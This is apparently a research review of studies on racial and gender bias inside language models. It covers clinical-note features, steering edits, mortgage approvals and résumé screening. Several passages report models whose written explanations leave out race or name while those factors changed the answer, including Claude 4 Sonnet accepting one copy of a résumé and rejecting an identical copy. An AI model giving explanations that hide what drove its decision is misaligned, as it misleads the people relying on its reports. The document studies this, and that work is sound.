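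The words that activate the feature are better evidence that it responds to more than explicit mentions of race. Some refer to conditions more common among Black patients in the United States, such as preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure during pregnancy). Others refer to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with similar associations in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so the pattern isn't limited to Gemma.

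The published descriptions of the features were unreliable for clinical notes because they came from general text. For example, one feature described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" activated on heart-valve replacements in the hospital notes. The researchers therefore had a Llama model write new descriptions based on clinical text.

A model's associations may also differ from those in the records it learned from. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) used 98 sentence templates to test ClinicalBERT, an older model trained on MIMIC-III notes. Of the significant associations between demographic groups and descriptions of patients, 65.6% contradicted the pattern in the notes. For Black patients, the figure was 80%. Correcting the records would not necessarily remove such associations.

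### Turning the feature up

To test whether the feature affects the model's answers, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models summaries of 500 hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They increased the feature's strength z by a multiple of M, the largest strength of any feature on that activation:

z′ = z + αM

They did the same with a feature for white patients. The models had to begin each answer by stating the patient's race, which showed whether the steering had worked.

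| Model | Feature | α | Answers stating that race | Change in "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Black | 0.03 | 100% | +51 points |
| 2B | White | 0.03 | 80% | −1 point |
| 9B | Black | 0.06 | 78% | +80 points |
| 9B | White | 0.9 | 100% | +9 points |

The feature for Black patients clearly affects the answer, but race may not be the reason. The feature also activates on arrests and gunshot wounds, so turning it up may suggest a violent history as well as a race. A simpler test would be to write the patient's race into the summary, leave the activations alone, and ask the same question. Ahsan and Wallace made matched pairs this way for their diagnosis tasks but don't report results for belligerence.

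The white feature is also an imperfect comparison. In the middle layers, Ahsan and Wallace found only candidates that activated on any use of the word "white", as in "white blood cell", so they took the feature from a later layer (19 instead of 12 in the smaller model, and 31 instead of 20 in the larger one). This change of layer may partly explain the difference between the Black and white results.

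### Explanations that leave out race

The models also had to explain each answer. Ahsan and Wallace searched the explanations from the steered runs for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none. In one example, the smaller model changed its answer from "No" to "Yes" after steering and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. A doctor reading this explanation would have no reason to think race had influenced the answer.

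Ahsan and Wallace call these explanations chain-of-thought reasoning, but the prompt asked for "Yes" or "No" first, so the model was justifying an answer it had already given. A model that reasons before answering might behave differently, although earlier studies they cite found unfaithful reasoning in that case too. A keyword search could also miss indirect references to race, such as a comment about the patient's background. The steering may have worked by suggesting a violent history, but the example explanation in the paper doesn't mention one either.

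Doctors are unlikely to notice the influence of race by reading the notes. Adam and colleagues removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes and showed ten of these notes to 42 physicians. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time, and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. A classifier given all of a patient's notes did much better. It rated a random Black patient as more likely to be Black than a random white patient 83% of the time on the Boston data and 78% on data from a New York hospital.

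### Invented patients

In the simplest test of removing the feature, Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition and state the patient's race. They generated 500 cases per condition and compared setting the feature to zero with instructing the models to avoid demographics based only on stereotypes. The table gives the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | No edit | Instruction | Feature set to zero |
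|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Setting the feature to zero lowered the share by 34 percentage points on average, about twice as much as the instruction did. Rebuilding the activations with the SAE could explain part of the drop, since it accounted for almost all of An and colleagues' improvement on gender in CLIP. Ahsan and Wallace don't report a control with random features.

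They treat a lower share as better, but by that standard the ideal model would never invent a Black patient. The right share depends on the purpose of the cases. If they should reflect the US population, survey data give a rough target for cocaine. *Examining the Intersection of Ethnoracial Disparities and HIV Status* reports that, among adults without HIV, 1.84% of Black people and 2.14% of white people had used cocaine in the past year. SAMHSA, the US agency that runs the national drug survey, puts the 2024 population aged 12 and over at 35.3 million Black and 170.6 million white people. Applying the adult rates to these populations gives

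Black share = (35.3 × 1.84%) ÷ (35.3 × 1.84% + 170.6 × 2.14%) ≈ 15%

The estimate changes with the definition of cocaine use. Drug Policy Facts' *Estimated Prevalence of Current Cocaine Use in the US* quotes a 2022 survey in which 0.9% of Black people and 0.3% of white people had used crack cocaine in the past year. With these rates, the same calculation gives 38%. Counting other racial groups would lower both estimates. A history of abuse isn't the same as use in the past year, so neither estimate is an exact target, but the edited model's 46% is above both.

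For fibroids and gestational hypertension, the target share of Black patients should be higher than Black people's share of the population, because both conditions are more common among Black women. An instructor might prefer a mix of patients that doesn't match the real frequencies, so that students learn to recognise a disease in anyone.

Larger reasoning models have a similar problem. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* compares 36,000 invented cases from OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 with published US statistics for 18 conditions. Black patients were over-represented by a median of 44% in o3-mini's cases and 31% in DeepSeek-R1's. But o3-mini's discrepancies ranged from −12% to +75%, so some conditions had too few Black patients. An edit that always lowered the share of Black patients would make that under-representation worse.

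### Diagnosis and pain treatment

For the realistic tasks, Ahsan and Wallace used summaries of real hospital stays and asked whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or uterine fibroids. They excluded summaries that would make the answer obvious, such as those containing the word "fibroid", and made two versions of each remaining summary, one with a Black patient and one with a white patient. They also used Q-Pain, a set of clinician-written cases in which every patient should receive pain medication.

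This time they removed several features at once. They chose seven features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one whose descriptions concerned race, ethnicity or nationality, and set them all to zero. They reported two measures, both based on the answer score:

answer score = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

A logit is the model's internal score for a possible next word. The answer change is the proportion by which the edit reduces the answer score. The racial gap is the Black version's answer score minus the white version's.

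These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the Black version of a note has an answer score of 5.0 and the white version 4.5. An edit that lowers both scores by 1 changes the answers by more than 20% on average but leaves the gap at 0.5. An edit that lowers only the Black version's score, to 4.5, changes the answers by only 5% on average but eliminates the gap. A small answer change therefore doesn't prove that an edit failed to reduce bias.

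| Task | Model | Racial gap before | Answer change | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% | None |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% | 0.05 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% | None |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% | None |

The edit closed about 17% of the gap for gestational hypertension and 10% for fibroids, and had no effect on the gap in the other three tasks. The fibroids gap was 0.51 before the edit. If the model gave a white patient a 50% probability of "Yes" for fibroids, it would give an otherwise identical Black patient 62% before the edit and 61% after. Setting race features to zero in five layers had about the same effect on the answers as doing so in one.

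Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly narrowed the gap in four of the five tasks. For cocaine abuse, the instruction over-corrected, making the model more likely to answer "Yes" for white patients. Prompting therefore worked better than steering in most of the realistic tasks, although it had worked less well for invented patients.

The gaps in the pain scores may also mean little for decisions. The smaller model slightly favoured giving medication to Black patients and the larger one slightly favoured white patients, but Ahsan and Wallace don't report how many answers changed from "Yes" to "No". In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) examined decisions directly in newer models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran the Q-Pain cases on 14 models and six other pain cases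 on 17. None of their 1,386 comparisons between patient groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

On Q-Pain, the models' pain ratings for different groups were equivalent to within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and one part of the study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's group. The same white male patients received the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

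### Why removing the race features did so little

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks race may be spread over more of the model and may be entangled with clinical concepts. Their SAEs may also have been too small to isolate it. The evidence best supports the idea that race is spread over more of the model, but none of the three explanations has been tested decisively.

Race seems to be less concentrated than gender. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They found that race was more dispersed than gender, which was concentrated in the middle layers, where patching it reliably changed the patient's gender in the output.

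Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found race information in many individual neurons of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used sentences from MIMIC-III notes that either stated race or hinted at it through a language or country. For white patients, the directions learned from hints pointed towards words such as "Russia" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language mentioned for white patients in that dataset. Removing a feature for the word "white" might leave such hints untouched.

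Hu and colleagues then asked the models to guess race from the hints alone. Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. To correct such mistakes, they reversed the selected neurons' activity and multiplied it by five. Reversing neurons tied to explicit race words stopped each model from giving its most common wrong answer and raised accuracy on these patients to between 75% and 100%. Reversing neurons tied to languages and countries worked less well, possibly because other parts of the network compensated.

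These corrections are easier than they look, because the test used only patients whom the models had misclassified. A model that could no longer answer "Asian" would do well on white patients wrongly classified as Asian, but misclassify Asian patients. Hu and colleagues also did not test whether the neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

Race is hard to separate from clinical facts in hospital notes. Adam and colleagues' classifier used words such as "sickle", "asthma" and "obese" as signs that a patient was Black, and "reddened", "pale" and "bruising" as signs that a patient was white. Some of these differences reflect how common a disease is. Others may reflect differences in care, since nurses should record bruising in everyone but may overlook it on darker skin. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each group lowered the classifier's score only from 0.83 to 0.73.

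Such clues can lead a model to reproduce discrimination in its training data even when it isn't given a patient's race. Adam and colleagues simulated a treatment that eligible white patients received more often, then trained a model to recommend it from notes without explicit mentions of race. A 30-point difference in the training data produced a difference of nearly 10 points in the recommendations.

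The racial gap in Ahsan and Wallace's diagnosis tasks must come from the added race word rather than from clues in the notes, because both versions of each summary contain the same diagnoses and the same descriptions of the patient. The word could still activate features for clinical concepts, such as hypertension, that nobody would remove as race features. This would be entanglement inside the model, and the notes alone can't show whether it occurs. In Q-Pain, the patient's name changes along with the race word, so part of the racial gap there could come from features for names.

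A direct test would find the features whose strengths differ between the two versions of a note. Researchers could copy those strengths from one version to the other, a few at a time, and measure how much of the gap disappears. If a handful of features closed the gap, that would mean Ahsan and Wallace had chosen the wrong ones. If closing it took hundreds, race would be spread across many features, and their descriptions would show whether they concerned race or medicine.

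SAE size could matter too. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) lists small SAEs and dispersed information as possible reasons why a search for race features in loan data failed. But a larger SAE might not help, because larger ones were often worse at removing unwanted cues in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark.

The length of the notes is an unlikely explanation. Removing the race features had the least effect on the pain cases, even though these averaged only 171 tokens, compared with 391 to 767 for the hospital summaries. The contrast with belligerence is easier to explain, because steering can make a feature much stronger than it would be in any real note, while setting it to zero removes only what was already there.

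### When sex and ancestry are medically relevant

A stronger edit could do more harm. Uterine fibroids and gestational hypertension depend on a patient's anatomy, so a model that no longer accounted for sex could suggest either for a man. Ancestry matters for some inherited diseases, such as sickle cell anaemia, although race is only a rough guide to ancestry. The feature for Black patients also responds to preterm labour and gestational hypertension, so removing it could make the model worse at handling those conditions. Ahsan and Wallace do not report diagnostic accuracy after the edit.

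How much a patient's group should matter depends on the other evidence. Suppose a disease affects 3% of one group and 1% of another, and a patient has a symptom ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The probability of disease is then about 24% if the patient is from the higher-risk group and 9% if from the lower-risk group. If the groups are equally large, a model that ignores them would estimate 17% for both. But with a test result a thousand times as common in people with the disease, the probabilities are 97% and 91%, so the group makes much less difference.

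Ahsan and Wallace argue that their diagnosis tasks should depend on the patient's own history, not on how common a condition is in a group. This is reasonable when the history is detailed, but they had removed the summaries with the most direct evidence. When evidence is weak, a doctor might reasonably consider how common the condition is in the patient's group. For fibroids, a gap of 0.51 would follow if Black women's odds of having them were about 1.7 times (e^0.51) those of white women, so some of that gap may be legitimate. The survey figures on cocaine use give much less support to a higher estimate for Black patients. In Q-Pain, any gap is a mistake because every patient needs medication.

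A fair test of sex bias therefore requires cases in which sex is irrelevant. Clinicians wrote such cases for *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), using medical texts and guidelines, and confirmed that the first steps towards a diagnosis should be the same for male and female patients with identical findings.

Prompting can also erase differences that matter. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) presents a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises when to treat groups differently. Telling models to be unbiased worsened performance in nearly every case and sometimes led them to reverse correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) points out that a model can also fail by treating groups differently in every situation, including those that require equal treatment. Ahsan and Wallace's instruction narrowed the racial gap in four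 tasks, but we can't tell from the gap alone whether the model also ignored something useful.

### Trajectory-guided steering

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, try to correct a model's mistakes without editing what it has learned about gender. Their method changes the final scores for "Yes" and "No" instead of moving activations along a demographic axis. They tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, which classified whether patients had each of 16 diseases based on their discharge summaries.

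Each prompt included the words "The patient is a", followed by a gender. When Sakib and colleagues changed only the stated gender, the model's answer changed in 9.7% of cases for gout and 53.5% for hypertension. They consider gender irrelevant to all 16 diagnoses, given the evidence in the summaries. But they left the summaries unchanged, so the stated gender could contradict a "he" or "she" in the text, which may have changed some answers.

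To decide whether to correct an answer, the method reads the model's preference at each layer by applying its final output step to the activation there. The margin m is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". The method compares an early margin, taken around the layer where the model first settles on an answer, with the margin at the last layer:

- If the two margins favour different answers, it leaves the answer alone.
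- If they agree and the margin has grown by more than a set threshold, it pushes towards the early preference.
- If they agree but the margin has grown less than that, it pushes against an early "Yes" and leaves an early "No" alone.

The correction is

m′ = m + 2αe

where α is the strength and e is the early margin, with its sign reversed when the method pushes against it. Suppose the early margin is 1.4 and the final one is 1.3, both favouring "Yes". The margin hasn't grown, so e is −1.4. With α = 0.5, the new margin is 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1, and the answer becomes "No". Pushing towards a preference can also correct mistakes, because the model sometimes generates a different answer from the one its layers favoured.

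The method fixed 17.7% of the model's errors and broke 1.3% of its correct answers. The share of answers that changed with the stated gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall. It fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes. It rose by more than 3 percentage points for venous insufficiency and for hypertriglyceridemia (high levels of certain fats in the blood).

The method fixed errors more often when gender had affected the answer. It fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender changed and 4.9% of those that remained. To check whether gender-dependent errors were easier to fix, Sakib and colleagues pushed every wrong answer towards the right one by the same amount. This fixed 13.7% of the gender-dependent errors and 14.8% of the others, so the difference came from how the method selects answers to correct.

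Trajectory-guided steering did much better than two steering methods that need labelled pairs of examples. On the same test documents, it fixed 146 more answers than it broke. The net gain was 19 for FairSteer, which steers only when a classifier detects bias, and 3 for a method that adds a difference in means. Asking the model to reason step by step fixed 35.7% of errors but broke 47.5% of correct answers. These results cover only fixed and broken answers, so they don't show which method made the model least sensitive to gender.

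The method doesn't search for gender, so it can't delete medically useful information about gender. It also can't determine whether a model used gender appropriately. On a second clinical dataset, the same settings reduced the share of answers that changed with gender from 37.2% to 33.9%. The same strength didn't work on a task about drug use, where α = 0.5 broke slightly more answers than it fixed, but α = 1 worked well. The method requires a fixed set of possible answers, and Sakib and colleagues have not tested it on race.

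## Mortgage decisions: equal approvals and a hidden race signal

In the clinical cases, changing a patient's stated race shifted the models' answer scores. But a model can also treat two groups alike while its activations differ consistently between them. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (May 2026), Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, asked language models to approve or deny mortgages and found no racial gap in the decisions. A direction found using labels still showed a consistent racial difference in the models' activations, but a search through SAE features found none recognisable as race.

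### Approvals for matched applicants

The main model was the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-3-12B. Tripathy and Buckmann generated 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair have the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value), but one has a typically Black name and the other a typically white name, from lists of 15 each. The researchers restricted the model's answers to "A" (approve) and "B" (deny). The model approves an application if the margin M, the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B", is positive.

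Gemma approved 407 applications with Black names (27.13%) and 409 with white names (27.27%). The decision differed within only 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the white name and 10 the Black name. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black applicants to 0.7 in favour of white applicants, so a substantial gap on this form is unlikely. The margins did not differ significantly either. Approvals rose with credit scores, so the decisions did depend on the applications' contents. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also treated the two groups alike.

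Other mortgage tests did find gaps. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, stated the applicant's race in short prompts to five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B. On average, minority applicants were less likely to be approved or got worse terms. A steering vector reduced the disparities by 33% on average. Among applicants with low credit scores, Mistral 7B quoted Black applicants higher interest rates than white applicants, although it was more confident about approving the Black applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann's test records only approvals, so it would miss that difference in rates.

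*Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* summarises an experiment that added race to real loan applications. Models from three leading firms recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap. Tripathy and Buckmann's finding of equal approvals is therefore limited to three models and one form, with race signalled by names.

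### The race direction across layers

Tripathy and Buckmann took the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. At each layer, they subtracted the white applicant's activation from the Black applicant's in every pair, then averaged the differences to get a labelled direction, μ.

In Gemma, the length of μ grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies the race signal and then suppresses it as a final safeguard, but the lengths alone are weak evidence for either claim.

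Activations tend to get longer from layer to layer. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that their average length in a 46-layer Gemma model rose from about 940 to 42,900. In the mortgage study, μ was about 1% of the size of an activation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so the race difference grew roughly in proportion to the activations. A longer vector also doesn't necessarily have more influence. Across the 50 behaviours in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the size of the difference between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked.

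The drop in the last layer may come from the software. Tripathy and Buckmann ran Gemma with the Hugging Face Transformers library. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that, for Qwen2 and Llama models, this library applies a normalisation step that rescales the last layer's activations before returning them, but returns those of earlier layers without it. If the same is true of Gemma 3, the length in the last layer isn't comparable with the lengths in earlier layers. For example, if normalisation shrinks an activation of length 120,000 to 800, a difference of 1,200 shrinks to 8, although it is 1% of the activation in both cases.

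Cosine similarity, which ignores length, also fits this explanation. The similarity between the two activations in a pair was close to 1 throughout the model and dipped slightly in the last layer. It should have risen there if the model had erased the differences between applicants. However, cosine similarity only measures the difference within each pair, so the part of that difference shared across pairs could still have shrunk.

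### Turning approvals into denials

Tripathy and Buckmann then added αμ to the activations. A positive α moves an application's activations towards the Black average, and a negative α moves them towards the white average. They tested this on 100 pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 applicants with white names and 31 with Black names. Adding αμ with α = 40 at a layer between 18 and 24 turned almost all of the 32 approvals for white names into denials. The same edit had little effect in early or late layers.

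They also tried the three other combinations of group, decision and direction. The table compares the results with what would happen if moving towards the Black average lowered the margin M and moving towards the white average raised it.

| Applications | Pushed towards | Expected result | Result in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names, approved | Black average | Denials | Almost all denied |
| Black names, approved | White average | No change | Few changed |
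| White names, denied | Black average | No change | Few changed |
| Black names, denied | White average | Approvals | Few changed |

The two edits push in opposite directions, so if one lowers the margin, the other should raise it. An ordinary axis would therefore make the two sets of approvals flip at different rates, though Tripathy and Buckmann expected similar rates if the model treated the groups symmetrically. The counterpart to turning white approvals into denials is turning Black denials into approvals, and this is the only result that departs from what an ordinary axis would predict.

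Even that result could reflect how far the applications started from the threshold. Suppose the push towards the Black average lowers every margin by 3 and the push towards the white average raises every margin by 3. An approval with a margin of 2 would fall to −1 and become a denial, but a denial with a margin of −5 would rise only to −2 and stay a denial. Gemma denied more than two-thirds of the applications, and many may have been far from the threshold. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report the starting margins of the steered applications, so the flip rates can't show whether the model responds more strongly in one direction. Comparing how much each push changes the margin would show this.

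In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on applications with Black names, and in later layers than in Gemma. Tripathy and Buckmann call this the opposite asymmetry, but they don't specify in their discussion whether approvals or denials flipped. If denials became approvals, the white direction would favour approval in Qwen, as the Gemma result suggests it does in Gemma, but the association would be reversed if approvals became denials.

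Llama-3.1-8B gave no reliable flips. At the layers where steering had an effect, the total probability of "A" and "B" fell below 50%, so the model was more likely to write something else. Blocking all other answers would have hidden this, since even a badly damaged model would then produce one of the two letters. Tripathy and Buckmann ran the same check on Gemma and kept its results. But a model can still answer in the right format when its answers no longer depend on the application. Checking whether approvals still rose with credit scores after steering would help to rule this out.

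### Forty times the average difference

At α = 1, the edit would move the average white application to the Black average. The strengths tested here ranged from 5 to 40, whereas the midpoint edit that Karvonen and Marks use on résumés moves each group's average by only half the gap. Since μ is about 1% of the size of an activation, α = 40 adds a vector about 40% as large as the activation. The resulting activation may be unlike anything the later layers receive from a real application.

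Large steering strengths can also magnify an influence that is normally too small to matter. Suppose a Black name lowers the margin by 0.05 on average, which would rarely change a decision and which a test might not detect. If the effect grows in proportion to the edit, α = 40 lowers the margin by 2, enough to turn an approval with a margin of 1.5 into a denial. The flips could therefore occur in a model where the race signal has almost no effect at its natural size and was never suppressed. They are equally compatible with Tripathy and Buckmann's inference that the model retains a potent race signal and has learned to suppress it.

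The edit might also affect which letter the model chooses rather than its decision about the application. "A" meant approval in every prompt, and Tripathy and Buckmann report no test with the letters swapped. The version of Gemma without instruction training approved every application, which they attribute to the letter "A" being more common in its training text. Gao, Peng and colleagues (*What Does Activation Steering Control?*, 2026) tested for this confusion with questions about whether a behaviour is expected, normal or taboo. They built steering directions with one assignment of letters to answers, then changed the assignment.

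When every answer had a new letter, steering still pushed the model strongly towards the old letter and slightly away from the intended answer. On a different dataset, the effect followed the answer's meaning instead of its letter. Gao and colleagues built their directions from pairs with different correct answers, so the directions necessarily contained information about letters. The mortgage pairs nearly always have the same answer, so the problem is less likely there. But any small trace of the letters would also grow fortyfold. Swapping the letters would be an easy check.

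### Unequal vector lengths

Tripathy and Buckmann ran two further experiments to show that μ carries a real race signal. In one, they took the race vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 flipped every white approval at α = 10, whereas layer 24's own vector needed much higher strengths. They conclude that the later layers amplify a signal relevant to the decision.

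The paper reports no adjustment for the vectors' lengths, and α multiplies the raw average. At α = 10, a vector of length 1,200 shifts the activation by 12,000. A vector of length 300 would need α = 40 to shift it as far. The difference between the groups only begins to grow around layer 24, so that layer's vector is much shorter than the one from layer 46. The layer 46 vector may have flipped more decisions at the same α simply because it shifted the activation further.

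In the other experiment, a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann built vectors from pairs in which both names were typically Black or both typically white. These vectors flipped far fewer approvals, but they were also much shorter. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that an average of differences is short when the individual differences point in opposite directions, even if each one is large. For example, differences of 3 and −3 average to zero. When both names come from the same group, the order of subtraction is arbitrary, so much of the difference cancels.

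The placebo shows that names from different groups produce a more consistent difference than names from the same group. This supports the existence of a group axis, although names signal more than race. It doesn't show that the axis has a special effect on decisions, because the placebo vector is a quarter as long and so steers only a quarter as strongly at the same α.

To correct for length, researchers can scale every vector to length one and set the strength as a share c of the activation's length:

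h′ = h + c‖h‖ × μ/‖μ‖

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, recommend this, along with random directions of the same length as a control. In their experiments, adding an unscaled concept vector moved activations by 12% to 27% of their length, depending on the model, so raw strengths mislead. They also found that the effect of steering rises with strength, then falls as the model's output deteriorates.

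Length alone probably doesn't explain the mortgage flips. Pushing the Black approvals towards the white average changed few decisions, even though the vectors were the same length as in the successful edit, so not every large push leads to a denial. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), real steering vectors shifted the targeted behaviour by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of equal length. The late-layer vectors are therefore unlikely to be pure noise, as Tripathy and Buckmann argue. It remains unproven that they have a stronger effect than layer 24's own vector, or that race is the part of them that changes the decisions.

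A stricter control would randomly swap the Black and white labels within pairs, average the differences again, and rescale the result to the length of μ. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used a similar control for a direction meant to stop a model from flattering users. It matched edits by how much each one disrupted answers to unrelated prompts. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect as the real one, but 4 of 320 directions computed from shuffled labels did. Those four pointed largely the same way as the real direction, so shuffling hadn't removed the signal. Researchers would therefore need to report how closely each control's direction matches that of μ.

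### The search for a race feature

Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for race using SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for the Gemma 3 models. They used SAEs with about 16,000 features at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. For each feature, they fitted a regression that predicts its strength from the applicant's group, controlling for credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. They ranked the features by the size of the group's coefficient. This ranking required group labels, although the SAEs had learned their features without them.

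None of the top features was recognisably connected to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that race may be spread over many features, or that the SAEs may be too small to have a separate feature for it.

They could have tested the second explanation with existing SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs with about 64,000, 256,000 and a million features for the same model at the same four layers, including versions adapted to its instruction-trained form. It also acknowledges that smaller SAEs can miss features that larger ones capture. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Ahsan and Wallace found a race feature in clinical notes using SAEs with about 16,000 features.

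The idea that race is spread over many features is plausible but untested. Researchers could run the difference between the two groups' average feature strengths through the decoder, as in the edit for occupation prompts in image generators, and compare the result with μ. If the two were close and hundreds of features contributed, race would be spread out. If they were far apart, the signal would mostly be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and could not be found by any ranking of its features.

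The SAE may well have missed the signal because it is so small. A difference 1% as long as the activation accounts for only 0.01% of the activation's squared length (0.01² = 0.0001), so leaving it out adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error. The SAEs at these layers are trained with a target average of 10, 50 or 150 active features per token. At the last token of a mortgage application, those features may represent larger components instead, such as the credit score or the required answer format.

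The choice of token could matter too. A feature for Black or white names would most likely activate on the name itself, but Tripathy and Buckmann compared activations at the end of the prompt, many tokens later. Ahsan and Wallace's search covered whole notes, so it could find a feature active on a single word. A feature search at the name tokens would show whether Gemma's SAEs represent race when the model reads the name.

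The ranking may also have missed a useful feature. Suppose one feature averages 503 for Black names and 500 for white names, with large variation in both groups, and another is always 1 for Black names and 0 for white names. The second feature separates the groups perfectly, but the first ranks higher because its coefficient is 3 rather than 1. Tripathy and Buckmann don't mention rescaling the features to prevent this. Ranking them by how well they distinguish the two groups would be safer.

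A feature could affect the decision even if its description doesn't mention race. Features described in terms of surnames or neighbourhoods, for example, might respond differently to the two groups. Tripathy and Buckmann did not recognise race among the features, but they report no test in which they steered with the top features or set them to zero, so they have not ruled out that some features influence approvals.

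### Audits that rely on label-free features

An auditor who searched these SAEs for race would have found no sign of it, although a simple average over matched pairs shows a consistent difference between the groups. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that feature audits may give a false sense of security. A feature search can miss a race signal that the model contains, so an audit for race should also test a labelled direction.

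A model can have a race signal in its activations without making unfair decisions. It might use the signal to address a customer correctly or to recognise a question about discrimination. In the tests on the standard form, the signal made no measurable difference to approvals. However, Tripathy and Buckmann found that adversarial prompts and light fine-tuning could produce racial gaps, so equal approvals under one set of conditions do not guarantee them under others.

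They suggest that regulators could require AI vendors to show that adding demographic vectors at critical layers doesn't systematically change outcomes. The result would depend heavily on the permitted strength, since the same model might pass at α = 5 and fail at α = 40. A vendor could also make μ look harmless by testing it at an insensitive layer. A usable standard would have to fix the strength relative to the natural gap between groups, require tests across layers, and compare the result with other vectors of the same length. It would also have to measure changes in the margin, because counting flipped decisions favours whichever group starts closer to the threshold.

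## Hiring and admissions: directions built from labelled examples

In the mortgage study, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, steering along a labelled race direction made decisions differ more by race. Karvonen and Marks used labelled directions to reduce differences in hiring decisions between demographic groups. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tried to do the same for hiring and university admissions. Both teams knew which group each example was meant to represent, so they didn't have to search for a demographic feature. Their results are a benchmark for features found without labels, which are worth the extra work only if they remove bias about as well or reveal a bias that nobody thought to label.

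### Bias that returns with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks gave language models 111 real résumés of IT workers under names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a three-paragraph statement of principles. When the prompt contained little else, the open models' interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by at most about 2 percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

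The researchers then added an employer's name, the job's location and text from the employer's careers page. With Meta's page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to nearly 12. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. They persisted when the researchers deleted the diversity passages from Meta's page, and also appeared with text from Palantir for a job in Texas.

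Asking commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering mostly removed the gap seen when the prompt included Meta's page. A gap of 5 to 8 points returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants. None of the explanations that Karvonen and Marks checked mentioned race or gender. In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations for two copies of a résumé both included the military background and unpolished formatting, but the model accepted the copy under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the one under Todd Baker.

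The top-10% instruction didn't make the open models very selective. With General Motors as the employer, they still accepted 42% to 79% of applicants, depending on the model and the anti-bias instruction. The test therefore shows that stricter wording can bring a gap back, but not how large the gap would be if the models accepted only one in ten applicants.

### The midpoint edit on real résumés

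Karvonen and Marks built their race and gender axes from short decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had generated with a language model in 2023. These scenarios are quite unlike résumés, so the experiment also tests whether the axes transfer to a different kind of text. Karvonen and Marks applied the midpoint edit at every layer and token, and found that scaling the axes by standard deviation helped limit the damage to Gemma-3's general knowledge.

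The table gives interview rates with Meta's page, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions, and the change in the MMLU knowledge score.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | −0.48 |
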